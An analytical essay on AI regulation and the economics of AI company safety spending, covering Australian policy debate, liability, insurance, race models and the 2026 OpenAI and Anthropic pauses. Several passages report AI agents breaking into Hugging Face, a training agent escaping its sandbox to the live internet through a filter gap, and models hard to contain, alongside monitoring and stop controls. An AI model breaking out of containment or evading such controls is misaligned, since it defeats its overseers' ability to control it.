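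By December the administration had in effect begun to require approval before companies released advanced models. It had also given the companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Most Americans were uneasy about AI before April, so general worry alone does not explain the timing. The new abilities and the warnings from inside the industry fit the timing better, though several things changed at once. A president can reverse such measures as quickly as he adopted them. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

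### Regulation as a last resort

Australia has debated unusually explicitly whether AI needs its own laws. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommends AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Under its approach, officials would first look for gaps in existing law and amend it where they can. They would write rules for AI only if neither those amendments nor rules covering all technologies would work. The report cites the EU's AI Act and an earlier Australian plan for mandatory safeguards in high-risk settings as examples of what to avoid.

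The Productivity Commission expects AI to add more than $116 billion to the Australian economy over ten years, and one of its commissioners, Stephen King, warned that economy-wide rules for AI could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity". Existing law also already covers some harms from AI. A company that illegally refuses to hire women breaks the same law whether a manager or a program makes the choice, so a separate law for the program may add paperwork without adding protection.

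Noetel replied that distrust holds back the use of AI more than regulation does. In his survey, 74% of Australians worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Nine in ten said that measures such as independent audits and mandatory safety testing would increase their trust. He also pointed out that aviation, nuclear power and medicines each have their own laws. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute likewise called for "a proactive regulatory response" so that individuals share in the gains from AI (UTS, 2025).

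Noetel's survey is weak evidence about adoption. People who say that audits would increase their trust may not use AI more often once audits are in place, and respondents can't feel the loss of a product that regulation kept off the market. His comparison with aviation is stronger. Existing law works mainly by punishing companies or compensating victims after the harm, which is adequate for an unfair loan decision. After a catastrophe, there might be no company able to pay and, in the worst case, no surviving victims to compensate.

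The cost test also gives a different result for a country of Australia's size. Suppose a law reduced the expected $116 billion by 5%, or $580 million a year, and a global AI disaster would cost Australia $200 billion. If the law halved the risk, it would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.58% a year. But American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models, so an Australian law might prevent only 1% of the risk. The probability would then have to exceed 29% a year for the law to be worth its cost. Under those assumptions, the Commission is right about Australian rules against catastrophe, even if the danger is serious. Most other countries could make the same calculation and leave others to address the risk, although together they might gain far more from an international agreement than it would cost them.

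## How perceived risk shapes companies' spending on safety

A company that adopts a safety measure pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It has more reason to pay for measures that customers, investors and legislators can see, since they may reward it. But the harm a system does often depends on work that outsiders never see, such as protecting a model's files from thieves. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons, but no published data show whether public fear made either company spend more on safety.

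### Visible safety and effective safety

Take two invented safety measures that cost $3 million each. One prevents far more harm, but customers can't see it. The other raises sales by $4 million, which for simplicity is all profit. The company would have to pay for a tenth of any harm:

| | Invisible measure | Visible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $8 million | $1 million |
| Part of that harm the company would have paid for | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
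| Extra profit from sales | $0 | $4 million |
| Cost | $3 million | $3 million |
| Company's net gain | −$2.2 million | +$1.1 million |
| Harm prevented minus cost | +$5 million | −$2 million |

The company buys the visible measure even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. If the extra sales come from rivals, society is worse off. This can happen without any dishonesty, since the company's managers may sincerely believe they are investing in safety.

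Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks rewards for visible safety can do a lot of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". However, recruits can only praise practices they have heard of. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

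The economist George Akerlof described a related problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose a carefully made AI product costs $12 per user to provide and is worth $16 to the user, while a carelessly made one costs $8 and is worth $10. Customers can't tell them apart. If they think half the products are carefully made, they will pay up to $13, and the careful companies survive. If they think only a quarter are, they will pay up to $11.50, so the careful companies lose money and leave. Only carelessly made products remain, even though customers would have paid more than $12 for one they knew was carefully made.

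Better information would solve the problem Akerlof described, but only part of the problem with AI. A user who knows exactly how safe a chatbot is will pay for protection against bad advice, but has much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using it to break into a hospital's computers.

### Liability, audits and insurance

Governments and insurers can change the company's calculation. These are the results for the invisible measure:

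| Change | Company's net gain |
|---|---|
| None | −$2.2 million |
| The company is liable for half the harm | +$1 million |
| A $0.5 million audit lets customers see the measure, and sales rise by $4 million | +$1.3 million |
| The company insures its tenth of the harm, and the insurer can't see the measure | −$3 million |
| The company is liable for half, and an insurer inspects the measure and passes on its savings | +$1 million |

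The invisible measure becomes profitable once liability makes the company pay for more than 37.5% of the harm ($3 million ÷ $8 million). If the company can afford only one of the two measures, the threshold rises to about 57%, because the invisible measure must then be more profitable than the visible one. Insurance weakens the incentive when the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, because both pay the same premium. Even an insurer that inspects everything can't offer a discount larger than the reduction in claims it expects, so insurance doesn't replace liability.

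Liability works worst for catastrophes, since no company could pay for all the damage. Amodei wants new AI rules to leave existing liability in place but doesn't think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, help only if the auditor examines things that affect harm. If auditors mostly check whether a company has published the right documents, the company will spend its money on producing those documents.

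### When safety encourages risk

People may respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman studied the seat belts and other devices that American law required in new cars from the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman projected the earlier trend in deaths forward and found that the rules had not reduced the total. Deaths inside cars appeared to fall and pedestrian deaths to rise, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer drove faster.

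Later research does not support an effect that large. Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's figures mixed cars with vehicles that the rules didn't cover, such as motorcycles. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that state laws that made people wear seat belts saved lives, and found no clear evidence that people drove more carelessly as a result. Risk compensation probably happens, but it seldom cancels the whole benefit.

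Risk compensation, or taking more risk because one feels protected, could be a bigger problem for AI companies than for drivers. In a review of the research, James Hedlund (2000) argued that people are more likely to compensate when they notice the protection, have a reason to take more risk and are free to do so. Most drivers forget about their airbags and gain little from speeding. An AI company knows what its monitoring software can catch, and it could gain customers by giving a closely monitored agent access to more sensitive systems. No study has measured how often companies compensate in this way.

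### Models of an AI race

Competition gives companies a reason to take more risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

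Suppose two teams know each other's capability. If the leader picks safety *s*, its rival can accept defeat, which is worth *s* × (1 − enmity), or overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − lead. The rival accepts defeat only if

s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − lead, which means s ≤ lead ÷ enmity

The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which its rival won't overtake:

| Lead | Enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster |
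|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is most dangerous when it is close and the rivals are bitter. They also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The last finding weakens the case for companies being more open about their capabilities, but it doesn't address openness about safety.

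Robert Trager and colleagues (2021) modelled what happens when research makes safety cheaper. In their model, developers divide their resources between safety and performance, and more powerful systems are harder to make safe. A developer may then use a safety advance to build a more powerful system. Suppose a system poses 10 units of danger and its safeguards stop 90% of it, leaving 1 unit. A new technique stops 95% for the same money, which would leave 0.5. If the company uses the improvement to build a system with 15 units of danger, 0.75 remain and half the benefit is lost. If it builds one with 30 units, 1.5 remain, which is more danger than before the safety advance.

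Something like this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method. It made models better behaved, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial race.

These models show what could happen under their assumptions, and nobody has fitted them to data on real companies. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything and that safety always slows a team down. But AI companies sell competing products side by side, and some customers won't buy a product they think is unsafe. The assumption about competitive pressure is more realistic. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by late 2026, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone.

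### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed down on their own several times in 2026:

| Decision | What happened first | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks | The model failed in new ways during limited internal use | Existing tests had missed the failures |
| August: OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability |
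| September: OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the public internet | A gap in its network controls |
| November: Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | A higher standard of security and alignment |

The July pause is the clearest case of a company acting on internal evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company used the failures to build new tests.

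The August pause had at least two causes, the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, both named in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards. The company had already committed to act on evidence like that about Astra in its *Preparedness Framework*, which required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, even if the model was never released.

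At the same time, lawmakers were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on a congressman's website. This political pressure may have influenced how much OpenAI did or how openly it spoke, but the break-in and the test results are enough to explain the timing.

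An incident triggered OpenAI's September pause in training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in a filter. OpenAI said it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

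Nine days before that incident, OpenAI was already under heavy public pressure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals after warnings from former researchers and several resignations. OpenAI then paused without its rivals after its own agent escaped. This suggests that an incident can bring about a pause when general alarm can't, though nine days is a short time to negotiate with competitors. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A pause in training might free some capacity for customers, so pausing may have been easier for OpenAI than it would have been at another time.

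After the September incident, OpenAI fixed the fault and also changed its rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI was training models offline and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An outside evaluator could test the 35-second limit.

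### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed a training run from November to January, and Amodei wrote that no incident at the company had prompted the delay. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face break-in and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He urged every company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. A rival's accident and faster progress therefore seem to have contributed to Anthropic's higher standard.

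Public pressure may also have contributed to the delay of Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. It is unclear whether Anthropic had decided on the delay by then.

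Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn.

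Anthropic's other new policy, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company keeps to the policy as progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. These delays are all far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

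A short postponement can still be worthwhile, because Amodei's main purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. If six weeks of work prevents a theft, it doesn't matter that powerful AI arrives only three days later. But outsiders can't see how much security has improved. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

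Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause costs Anthropic sales but doesn't reduce the danger from models it uses internally.

### What employees fear

Some employees doubt that their companies are doing enough about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models were hard to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit first.

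OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen people are too few to show what thousands of employees think, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. These sources' claims about the models are more informative than their claims about general opinion, because they describe tests few outsiders have seen. The article appeared six days before Anthropic announced its delay, but the company had already mentioned the delay in its reply, so the article didn't cause it.

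### What companies spend on safety

Safety budgets are mostly secret, and the few published figures are hard to compare. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If those models account for a tenth of all its computing, monitoring adds only about 2% to the total. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These are large reassignments, but nobody can calculate the increase without knowing how many people worked on safety before.

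Promises to spend on safety are even less reliable. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, never received that share. The promise was highly visible, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

No published data link public fear to safety budgets. To find such a link, a researcher would need several years of spending data from several companies that define safety the same way, and would have to separate the effect of public opinion from the effects of incidents and new capabilities. But companies disagree about what counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could count the same engineers under safety or product development.

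### Insurers and investors

Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By contrast, the start-up Armilla began selling cover for failures of AI tools in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

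An insurer may exclude AI because many losses could happen at once, even if it doesn't think AI is very dangerous. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, for an expected total of $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be between $80 million and $120 million, and an insurer can easily set a price. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. If insurers stay out of the market, AI companies lose a possible source of outside inspection.

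There is little evidence from investors, because Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November. They rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. Investors may have thought that more caution would prevent an expensive accident or stricter laws. But Nolan also reports rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have made the company look more valuable, and one morning's trading isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

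Investors can also punish a harmless mistake. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making an error about a space telescope. The error suggested that Google was falling behind. A company that learns from such reactions will work hard to avoid public embarrassment, which may not prevent harm.

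### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating danger, since warning that a product could threaten civilisation makes it sound extremely powerful. Strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $10 million.

In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release its language model GPT-2 in full, saying that people might misuse it. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the whole model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning proved excessive for GPT-2, but it may still have been sincere, because nobody had much experience with such systems at the time.

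Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger objection. He points out that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A company in the lead could benefit if everyone slowed down together, even if its chief executive believed his own warning.

Defenders point to what the companies have given up. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but only if the company loses something by it. If investors reward a delay with a 7% rise in the share price, an insincere company might announce one too. Amodei's support for existing liability is harder to explain as self-interest, because victims have more reason to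 sue a rich company than a start-up that couldn't pay.

The theory that AI companies exaggerate the risks also can't explain the evidence from outside the companies. A British government institute found that OpenAI's models could break into a well-secured test network, and the victims of the summer's break-ins were real organisations. The employees who spoke anonymously to Axios accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks, which does little to promote their companies.

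Companies have reasons to understate danger as well. They benefit most if people believe that future AI will be enormously powerful and that the product on sale today is safe. Their warnings about the future may therefore be too strong and their assurances about current products unreliable, so it makes sense to check the two separately. Few of the warnings are precise enough to check. Amodei gave a timeframe for one in his September essay, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Even if no swarm has done so by September 2027, one could still have been capable of it, so testing the claim would require experiments on the models themselves.
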